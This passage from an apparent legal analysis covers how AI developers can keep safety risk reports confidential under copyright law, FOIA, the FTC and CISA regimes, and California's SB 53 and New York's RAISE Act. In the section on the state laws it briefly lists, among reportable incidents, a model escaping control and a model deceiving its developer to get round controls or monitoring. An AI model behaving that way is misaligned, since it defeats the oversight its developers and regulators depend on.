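The owners of the SAT and two other tests did better in *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York. By then New York's expert had conceded that he would not recommend reusing disclosed questions without more research. The judge found that three of the four fair use factors favoured the test makers. The first favoured neither side, because New York's purpose was admirable but it was merely copying the tests. He granted a limited preliminary injunction, under which the College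 Board, for example, had to disclose up to four SAT papers a year but could keep any others secret. He refused to suspend the duty to file studies and evaluation reports, because the test makers could not explain how filing them would cause irreparable harm.

An AI developer's private test questions resemble the exam papers. If the questions become public, they may enter a future model's training data, and that model's score will no longer show what it can do. A risk report is closer to the studies that New York could still collect. A developer would therefore have a better copyright argument against a state that tried to publish its test questions than against one that demanded its findings. The argument is weaker still against a law that lets the developer write a new document for the public and redact it, as California's SB 53 does.

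A developer that wanted to stop a state from copying its documents would also need to act early. The Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from copyright damages. Owners can still seek an injunction against state officials, as the test makers did, but an injunction is little help after publication.

### Government use in Britain and Australia

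In Britain, section 48 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets the Crown (the government) copy a work, issue copies to the public and put it online if the copyright owner sent it to the Crown, or allowed someone else to send it, in the course of public business. The Crown may do this only for the purpose for which it received the work, or for a related purpose that the owner could reasonably have anticipated. The permission does not cover a work that is already published, unless the Crown itself published it under this section.

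If the developer sends the example report to the AI Security Institute so that its staff can test the planned safeguards, the institute can make copies for the testers. Publishing all 60 pages would be harder to justify as a related purpose, though easier if the institute had said beforehand that it published such material. An agreement to the contrary overrides section 48, so the developer can remove any doubt about publication with one sentence in its agreement with the institute. The section probably does not cover a leaked copy, because it requires the copyright owner's permission for the original communication.

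Other exceptions in the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* leave the owner less room to negotiate. Copying for parliamentary or court proceedings does not infringe copyright, and a statutory inquiry can reproduce the developer's text in its published report. Anything an Act of Parliament specifically authorises is also exempt, which should protect an authority that answers a freedom of information request. These exceptions do not override separate duties of confidentiality.

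Britain also has a database right, which protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. The right may not cover a large table of test scores, because courts have distinguished investment in collecting existing data from investment in creating it, and a developer creates scores by running tests. Where the right does apply, *The Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997* give the Crown a matching permission to use data that it receives in the course of public business.

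Australia also lets government use the work, but may require it to pay. Surveyors in New South Wales drew up plans that landowners needed for the state's land register, and the state copied the plans and sold copies to the public. According to Mondaq's *High Court case considers special copyright rules that apply to the Crown*, a lower court rejected the state's claim that it owned the copyright, but found that the surveyors had given it an implied licence to use the plans. The High Court of Australia held in *Copyright Agency Limited v State of New South Wales* (2008) that the state had to pay the surveyors fairly.

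The court saw no need for an implied licence, because Australian law already allowed the state to use the plans in return for payment. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Use under an implied licence* says it is unclear how far the ruling extends, and quotes a warning against generalising from survey plans to other works that government receives. The payment also took years to settle. The Copyright Tribunal of Australia's *Copyright Agency Limited v State of New South Wales* (2013) came five years after the High Court's decision, and the case has a 2003 file number. Since nobody buys risk reports, a developer with a similar claim could wait years for a small payment.

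### The EU exception and Germany's leaked military reports

Article 5(3)(e) of the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive allows member states to permit the use of copyrighted works for public security and for the proper conduct or reporting of administrative, parliamentary or judicial proceedings. This exception should let a regulator copy a developer's documents during an investigation, though the details depend on national law and the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. It does not give the public a right to see the documents, because other rules govern access and confidentiality.

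The most useful European case on leaked official reports began when the German newspaper group Funke Medien asked for military briefings on the war in Afghanistan. Courthouse News reports that the government refused on national security grounds, but Funke got the briefings from an undisclosed source and put them online. The government then tried to use copyright to suppress them, and a court in Cologne ordered Funke to take them down.

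In *Funke Medien NRW GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to create a general press exception beyond those in the Directive. But it told the German courts to decide first whether copyright protected the military reports at all, which it would only if they were an intellectual creation that reflected their author's personality. The court's legal adviser had doubted this because the reports were purely informative and used neutral, standardised language, according to IPPT's *Opinion AG CJEU no copyright protection a simple military report*. The law firm Wiggin notes that the court also thought the exception for reporting current events might cover the publication. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied that exception in 2020 and ruled for Funke, without deciding whether the reports were protected.

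In the example report, European copyright may therefore be weakest in the parts that follow a form. The developer makes many choices of structure and expression when it argues that its safeguards are adequate, but far fewer when it fills in standard fields for an incident's date, cause and response. A regulator that imposes a uniform template could leave developers with less copyright in what they submit.

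### Who owns an evaluator's report?

An evaluator normally owns the copyright in the report it writes, even if the developer paid for the work. In the United States, a developer automatically owns reports written by its own staff, but to own an evaluator's report it needs either a signed transfer of the copyright or a written agreement that the report is a "work made for hire". Such an agreement works only if the report belongs to one of nine categories in the statute, and a safety review doesn't clearly fit any of them. Tests are on the list, so a developer might be able to own commissioned test questions as works made for hire, although Congress probably had exams for people in mind.

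The developer keeps its copyright in any passages the evaluator quotes, but has no copyright in the evaluator's conclusions. If METR read an unpublished risk report and explained in its own words why the reasoning was weak, the explanation would belong to METR. But METR might not be able to publish it, because terms like OpenAI's can keep an evaluator's own writing confidential.

Different rules apply to government evaluators. In the US, works that federal employees write as part of their duties have no copyright. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation releases a report by its own staff, anyone can reprint the staff's text, but the developer can still object to the reprinting of long passages it wrote. In Britain, section 163 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives the Crown copyright in what its officers write in the course of their duties. This should apply to reports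 by the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department.

### Text written by AI

A developer may have no American copyright in the parts of a risk report that a model wrote. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image and named his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. It did not decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool.

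In a report published that year, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally do not give users enough control over a model's output to count as its author. People can still own the text they write themselves and their creative choices in editing and arranging the output. If a model drafted the example report from internal test data and two employees corrected it, the developer might own little more than the corrections and some of the structure. Applicants for copyright registration also have to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. To sue over a leaked report, the developer might therefore have to reveal how much of it a model wrote.

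Britain's 1988 Act gives copyright in computer-generated works to the person who made the necessary arrangements, though in 2024 the government consulted on abolishing that rule. No country's trade secret law requires a human author. If a model writes an accurate description of a secret architecture, the developer can protect the architecture as a trade secret even if nobody owns the copyright in the description.

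### Takedown notices

Copyright gives a developer one fast way to respond to a leak. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an owner can notify a website host that a user has posted an infringing copy. A host that removes the copy promptly avoids liability for damages, so most hosts comply. The owner does not need to register the work or go to court first. The person who posted the copy can object, and the host then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Trade secret law has no comparable procedure.

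A takedown notice works best against a complete copy of the document. The copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, and is liable for damages if it knowingly makes a false claim of infringement. In 2003, students and others posted leaked internal emails from Diebold, a maker of electronic voting machines. Diebold sent takedown notices to internet providers that hosted or linked to the emails, some of which discussed flaws in the machines. A federal court in California ruled in 2004 that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, because no reasonable owner could have believed that posting the emails about technical problems infringed copyright. Diebold agreed to pay $125,000.

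If a developer found the whole example report on a file-sharing site, it could send a takedown notice with some confidence. Sending one against a web page that quoted two paragraphs of the incident account to criticise the company would be much riskier. Even a justified notice might come too late, since readers could already have downloaded the report or posted it with a host in another country.

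### A journalist quotes the report, then restates it

Suppose someone leaks the example report to a journalist, who writes two articles. The first quotes 400 words from the incident account and the planned safeguards. The second gives the test scores and describes the incident in the journalist's own words.

The first article copies protected text, so in the United States the journalist would need to show fair use. Like *The Nation*, the journalist quoted an unpublished and confidential document without permission. But the developer did not plan to sell excerpts, so it lost no fee like the one from *Time*. The Second Circuit noted in the medical test case that harm from criticism does not count as harm to a work's market. The journalist would have a good defence for short quotations whose exact wording matters, such as a sentence in which the developer called a known danger acceptable. Printing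 pages of the safeguards plan would be harder to justify when a summary would have informed readers just as well.

The journalist's position is less certain in Europe. The EU's exception for quotation covers only works already lawfully available to the public, so the journalist would have to rely on the exception for reporting current events, as Funke did. Britain has a similar exception, but in 2001 the Court of Appeal ruled against the *Sunday Telegraph*, which had quoted at length from a leaked note of a meeting between the politician Paddy Ashdown and the prime minister.

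The second article does not infringe copyright in any of these places, even if it lists all the scores in a new table. A claim could arise only if the journalist followed the original too closely, such as by rewording the incident account sentence by sentence, because the U.S. Supreme Court described the law as unsettled on how far copyright protects the way a writer combines facts. If the journalist wrote a fresh account, the developer would have to rely on trade secret law for any scores that qualified, or sue whoever broke a promise by leaking the report.

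## Can the public get documents that US federal agencies hold?

If a developer has given the federal government a copy of its risk report, a journalist can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. The developer can usually stop the release of the technical parts. It has a weaker case for blocking the incident account, and a weaker case still for blocking anything the government wrote about the model.

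Suppose the developer voluntarily gives the example report to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The journalist then sends the department a FOIA request.

### Is the report an agency record?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers "agency records". The Congressional Research Service explains that a document qualifies if an agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. This can include documents written by companies. Requesters do not have to be American or give a reason, so a rival could request a developer's safety report. Courts have held that foreign governments also have access rights.

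The request must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. A request for "all risk reports received from this company in 2026" would probably meet that standard. The department must make a reasonable search and respond within 20 working days, though agencies often take much longer.

A document is not an agency record if the agency could obtain it but never does. If officials read the report on the developer's laptops and keep no copy, the department probably has nothing to release except their notes. On-site reading therefore gives a developer more protection under public records law than under trade secret law.

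### What does "confidential" mean?

Of FOIA's nine exemptions, Exemption 4 matters most to companies. It covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else and that is privileged or confidential. The statute does not define a trade secret, and courts have used two definitions, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. Since 1983 the D.C. Circuit, which decides many FOIA appeals, has limited the term to things like formulas and processes used in making goods. A model's architecture might fit that definition, but a table of test scores would not. Most of the example report would have to qualify as confidential commercial information to be withheld under Exemption 4.

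The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* traces how the meaning of "confidential" changed. From 1974, courts treated a company's information as confidential if disclosing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit limited that test to documents that companies had to submit. The court protected voluntary submissions whenever the company did not customarily release the information to the public.

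The 1992 case, Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC, involved an arrangement unusually similar to AI safety reporting. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear power companies set up an institute to study safety problems at their plants. The institute gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them, and the court let the commission refuse an advocacy group's request for them.

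The Supreme Court replaced both tests in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamp payments. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the payment figures. After a trial, a judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade group intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court.

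The court held that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA, and that companies don't have to show substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, because the Department of Agriculture had clearly given one.

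The Department of Justice advises agencies to consider both conditions until courts settle the point. In its view, an assurance can be express, such as a letter, a regulation or a notice on the agency's website, or implied by how the agency has treated similar information. A company that submits a document after the agency has announced that it will publish such material cannot call it confidential. Because CAISI has a short history and has published evaluations of models, a developer should get a written assurance before it sends anything rather than rely on an implied one.

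The developer also has to show that it keeps the information private. If it publishes a redacted risk report, it can still claim that the redacted passages are confidential, but not the passages it published. Industry practice also counts as evidence, so if most rivals publish their scores on a certain test, a requester could argue that developers do not customarily keep such scores private.

Sharing the report with an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement should not stop it from counting as confidential. In Department of Justice v. Landano (1993), a case about people who gave information to the FBI, the Supreme Court accepted that a statement can be confidential even if the speaker expects a limited number of others to learn of it. The careless email described in the trade secret section would be harder to reconcile with a claim of confidentiality, particularly if the developer had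 sent several like it.

### Does an embarrassing incident count as commercial information?

Exemption 4 protects more information than trade secret law does because the information does not have to be valuable to a rival. It must still be commercial or financial, and courts have not clearly established when information about safety incidents meets that requirement.

At an earlier stage of the nuclear case, in 1987, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the safety reports were commercial, partly because news of safety problems could affect the power companies' fortunes. The same court was stricter in 2023, in a case brought by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group seeking records about companies that supplied the government with a drug for executions. It held that information does not become commercial merely because its disclosure would have commercial consequences.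 A developer that wants to withhold an incident account would therefore have a stronger argument that the account describes how its product and business operate than that customers might leave if they read it.

Under a law Congress passed in 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In Seife v. Food and Drug Administration (2022), a dispute over drug trial records, the Second Circuit held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial and financial interests. Harm to those interests is therefore still relevant to withholding, even though the Supreme Court removed harm from the definition of "confidential".

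An agency must also release whatever remains after it removes the exempt passages, so the journalist is more likely to receive a heavily redacted copy than a refusal.

| Content of the example report | Likely result of the request | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Withheld until the developer publishes them | Whether rivals publish similar scores |
| Architecture details | Withheld | Little, if the developer guards them consistently |
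| Incident account | Partly released | Whether the events are commercial information |
| Planned safeguards | Withheld | Whether release would foreseeably harm the developer |

### How does the developer learn of the request?

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to warn companies before releasing confidential commercial information. A company can mark information as confidential when submitting it or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the agency thinks it may have to release marked material, it must normally notify the company and give it a reasonable period to object. If the agency rejects the objection, it must explain why in writing and give its planned release date.

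The order does not require an agency to notify the company if the agency has already decided to withhold the document. It also gives companies no right that they can enforce in court, although agencies have written its procedures into their own regulations. According to the Department of Justice, many of those regulations define the protected information broadly, without requiring competitive harm.

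The developer should prepare its objection carefully, because a court that later reviews the agency's decision will usually look only at what the agency had in front of it. The objection should go through the report passage by passage, identify the employees and outsiders who can read each part, and explain how release would damage the business. It should also attach any written assurance from the agency. If a system card already describes the same incident, the developer should say so, since the journalist will probably find it anyway.

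### Can the developer sue to block release?

The developer can sue to prevent disclosure, but not under FOIA. In the leading case, Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), Chrysler tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about the make-up of Chrysler's workforce. The Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA* explains that the Supreme Court rejected two of Chrysler's legal grounds. FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to, so the statute gives a company no right to prevent disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) does not give a company a right to sue either.

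The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose business information without legal authority. An employee who is convicted faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job. The Act covers far more than trade secrets; one court described it as reaching "practically any commercial or financial data" that federal employees collect. But only the government can prosecute, so the Act is of little use to a developer whose complaint is about the government.

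The court left companies one route, which is to challenge the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or unlawful, and a release is unlawful if the Trade Secrets Act prohibits it. The D.C. Circuit held in CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan (1987) that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. An agency that accepts that a passage falls under Exemption 4 therefore can't choose to release it unless another law authorises the release.

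In these suits, called reverse FOIA actions, the company bears the burden of justifying secrecy. Courts normally review the agency's record and take new evidence only if the agency's procedures were severely defective. A court will not hear the case until the agency has made a final decision to release the documents, and it will dismiss the case if the requester withdraws. One federal court held in 1992 that a company has no plausible claim of this kind once the documents are public.

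The cases in the Department of Justice's guide all predate Argus Leader, and in many of them the company lost because it could not prove competitive harm. A developer should have a better chance under the new definition, at least for information it has guarded carefully.

If the department withholds the report, the journalist can sue instead. A federal judge will then decide the matter afresh, and the department will have to justify its refusal. The developer can ask to join the case, and the grocers' experience suggests that it should, because the department may stop defending its refusal while the developer still wants the report withheld.

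### Do CAISI's agreements add protection?

Congress wrote a stronger rule for cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to joint research. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), the government must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner, so the agency has no discretion to release them.

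The section also lets the laboratory withhold information that the joint research produces, including from FOIA requesters, for up to five years if the information would have been confidential had it come from the partner. This could matter a great deal to a developer because Exemption 4 covers information that the government obtained from someone else, so it fits poorly with scores from tests that CAISI ran itself. Without the research-agreement rule, a requester may have a better chance of getting CAISI's results than of getting the developer's own report, although another exemption could cover drafts and internal advice.

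It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with developers fall under this rule. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, and a spokesperson used the same term for the updated versions in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre does sign cooperative research agreements with others, including one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computation, which NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

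The statute defines these agreements by what each side contributes, whatever the document is called. CAISI supplies staff and expertise, and developers supply models, so a memorandum might qualify. But if neither side had called it such an agreement, a developer would have trouble persuading a court that it was one. NIST's May 2026 announcement mentions information-sharing and classified testing but no confidentiality terms. A developer that wants the five-year protection should have the agreement cite the statute.

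CAISI currently seems unlikely to publish much voluntarily. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) records a June request that it resume releasing its findings. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). The centre's website, maintained by NIST, does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. But an agency that stops publishing still has to answer FOIA requests, and journalists then have more reason to send them.

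### What if the White House is involved?

The voluntary route for early access to models is harder to assess. President Trump's order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality requirements, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If an official broke those requirements, a developer would need to base its claim on a signed agreement or a statute.

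The White House's unpublished framework probably contains the requirements. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the thresholds for choosing models are classified, but the framework itself is not. The government would therefore need a reason other than classification to refuse a FOIA request for the framework. Constantin also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, those companies and Meta had not seen the details shortly before the White House briefed them. Both accounts may be right if the framework changed after the draft. A company that was not at the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing how the government will treat its documents.

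CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the reviews or disclose who took part.

Classification would protect a developer's information from FOIA requests, because Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security material. A separate statute lets the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the framework covers, withhold information about its activities. But the government controls secrecy under both rules. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might not see a classified assessment of its own model. If it did, it could not publish a favourable result without permission.

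In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of the centre's parent institute was also serving as its acting director. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

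The change could affect public access because FOIA does not cover every part of the White House. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act excludes the president's immediate staff and units whose only function is to advise and assist him. Courts have ruled that it covers the Office of Management and Budget but not the National Security Council. The Associated Press did not name the office the centre's staff were reporting to.

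The journalist can still request the example report from the Commerce Department if the centre keeps its copy, regardless of who else has read it. If the only government copy goes to the National Security Council, FOIA does not apply to it while the president is in office. The public can generally request presidential records starting five years after the president leaves office, but restrictions on confidential business information can last longer.

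### Are documents safer when the FTC demands them?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on subjects including safety incidents and safeguards. Developers voluntarily give CAISI much the same documents, but different rules govern those that the FTC obtains by subpoena.

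Section 21 of the Federal Trade Commission Act exempts material from FOIA if a company supplied it in an investigation of possible violations, either under compulsory process or voluntarily in place of it. The exemption depends on how the FTC got the document, not on whether it contains commercial information, so an account of a model's misbehaviour gets the same protection as a description of its architecture.

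For other material that a company marks as confidential, the FTC must give the company at least 10 days' written notice if it disagrees with the marking and intends to disclose the material. The company can then ask a federal court to block the disclosure. Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, this statute gives the company an express right to sue.

A developer that gives the FTC a report under subpoena has better protection from public requests than one that volunteers the same report to CAISI. But the FTC can use the report against the developer. It can introduce confidential documents in its own proceedings or in court, where the developer may have to ask a judge to keep them sealed. It can also share them with other law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality. It can't withhold them from Congress, but it must tell the developer about a congressional request.

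The protection also covers only the FTC's copy of the document. If the developer had already given the example report to CAISI, the journalist could request that copy from the Commerce Department under the ordinary rules.

### Which federal laws rule out waiver?

None of these rules contains a general clause that a company keeps its other legal protections when it submits a document. Congress did include such a clause in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires certain companies to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under that clause, submitting a report does not waive any privilege or legal protection, including trade secret protection.

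The Act also exempts the reports from FOIA and from state and local public records laws. It prevents litigants from using them as evidence and limits how regulators can use information they obtained solely through a report. Together, these provisions address most of the ways a candid report could hurt the company that wrote it.

The no-waiver clause probably matters most for legal privilege, since a duty of confidence already preserves trade secrets. Most federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily shows privileged advice to the government loses the privilege against everyone else. Under the 2022 Act, a company can include its lawyers' analysis in a report without that risk, though leaving it out would usually be wiser.

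The Act protects only some of the reports an AI developer might make. CISA's rules may not require the developer to report, but the protections also cover voluntary reports of cyber incidents. If someone broke into the developer's network and stole a model, the developer could report the theft to CISA with all these protections, but the Act would not apply if a model deceived its testers without breaching any computer's security. The developer might therefore have to split the incident account in the example report between the two regimes.

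Congress could extend the same protections to AI risk reports, but the main proposals of 2026 have drawn attention for other reasons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would authorise $100 million for CAISI. The Associated Press reports that the centre now receives $10 million a year. By July the draft had not been introduced, and it lacked the support of most Democrats because of a provision overriding state laws. The sponsors had also tried to pass parts of it separately, but a procedural rule blocked an attempt to add similar funding to another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act.

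In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to revise the wording of that provision.

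A better-funded centre would probably collect more documents from developers, so the confidentiality clauses of any new law would matter more. A clause that only required officials to protect confidential business information would add little to Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. To prevent the incident account from being released under FOIA, Congress would have to exempt the whole submission, as it did for cyber incident reports. That exemption would also withhold the parts of a risk report that the public might otherwise get under FOIA.

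## What do California and New York keep confidential?

California and New York require developers of advanced AI models to publish general accounts of how they manage risk, and let them report incidents to the state confidentially. Neither state requires a developer to hand over a full risk report. The developer instead writes shorter documents for the public and for officials, so much of its control over disclosure comes from choosing what to include, before it makes any redactions.

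California's rules come from its legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, having agreed with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment copies most of California's wording.

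### What developers must publish

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

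California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the extra detail as an improvement on California's law. Neither statute defines how much detail is enough, so the difference may depend on how strictly New York enforces its law.

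A smaller developer's transparency report can contain little more than contact details and the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers can leave out test results about lesser dangers. For dangers that qualify, they must publish a summary but don't have to publish a table of scores. Training data falls under a separate California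 law, which xAI has challenged in xAI v. Bonta.

### What only the state receives

Developers send the state reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers must also send regular summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments that concern internal use of their own models. Developers do not have to publish either document. Officials could learn from the summaries about a model that the company has not yet announced.

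Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

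Only the last category can occur without anyone being harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither law would require the developer to report the theft unless it fitted another category. Many events that would embarrass a developer are therefore never reported to the state.

The incident report can be short, and neither statute requires a technical explanation of the cause. New York's regulator could ask for more, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. California's agency has no comparably broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

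| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
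| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Who else may receive incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
| Who else may receive internal-use summaries | The statute names nobody | Other governmental entities |
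| Trade secret risks when passing reports on | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither statute sets a fine for failing to report.

### How far the public records exemptions reach

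California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act, the state counterpart of FOIA. The exemption covers the whole document, whatever it contains, so the developer does not have to prove that the reported incidents are commercial information, as it would have to under FOIA.

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify limits on public access. They justified exempting the reports by saying that releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not mention trade secrets. The danger of hampering a response presumably fades once the incident is over, but the exemption has no end date.

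New York exempts incident reports from its Freedom of Information Law in similar terms. Its exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers summaries that developers submit under section 1421 of the statute, but section 1422 requires developers to submit them. California put this requirement in its transparency section, and New York's drafters seem to have moved it without updating the cross-reference. A requester could argue that the exemption covers nothing, but a court would probably read it as the legislature evidently intended, particularly since another clause requires the office to set up a confidential way to submit the summaries. Until lawmakers correct the mistake, a developer would be wise to mark any trade secrets in its summaries as well.

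In both states, officials can pass incident reports to other parts of government without asking the developer, so public records laws don't fully determine who sees them. New York's law is looser because its office can send reports to any governmental entity without having to weigh the risk to trade secrets. The office can also pass on internal-use summaries. California's list of onward recipients covers incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A California developer therefore has more reason to expect that an internal-use summary will stay within that office.

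New York's exemption applies to any report that its office passes to another public body, but a state legislature can't exempt a document from a federal statute. If either state sent an incident report to a federal agency, a journalist could request that copy under FOIA, and the agency would have to decide whether the report was confidential commercial information.

The same could happen if a developer reports directly to the federal government. Both states can designate a federal reporting regime that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer can then follow that regime instead. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's law does not, so the federal government might hold the only government copy.

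The exemptions also may not cover urgent warnings. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, and that might be a local police force. The exemptions apply to reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services or to New York's office, and not clearly to a warning sent straight to the police, although other exemptions for police records might protect it. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that in New York, a developer that has warned the police must still file its ordinary report within 72 hours.

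California must produce annual public reports on incidents from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. The reports will contain combined figures without names, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few companies train models this large, readers may still be able to guess which developer an unusual incident involved.

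An exemption from public records law is also narrower than the protection Congress gave cyber incident reports. Neither state's law preserves legal privilege in what a developer submits or prevents litigants from using a report as evidence, so the developer should keep its lawyers' analysis out of both documents.

### What developers may redact

California and New York have almost identically worded redaction rules. A redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Developers can't redact information just because it is embarrassing, or because it is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret. The rules are therefore stricter on paper than Anthropic's policy for its risk reports, which allows redactions on grounds the policy doesn't list.

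In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the justification, so "trade secret: details of a testing method" might be enough.

Neither law defines a trade secret. California developers can use the definition in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which the state has adopted. New York is the only state that has not adopted it. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 included a definition close to the federal one, but the March amendment removed it. A New York developer may now have to rely on the state's case law to decide what it can redact.

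The redaction rule applies to documents a developer publishes, not to those it sends to the state. In practice this gives officials little extra information, because a developer that must submit a summary can leave out the sensitive details.

Officials also have no express right to read redacted text. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer could be liable if its redactions made the remaining text misleading. But the attorney general would need some reason to suspect a problem before investigating, and the best evidence of one would be in the redacted text.

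Journalists have even less chance of challenging a redaction. The company keeps the unredacted document, so journalists can't request it from the government, and there is no agency decision for a judge to review. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and New York's law bars private lawsuits over violations.

### The audits that both states dropped

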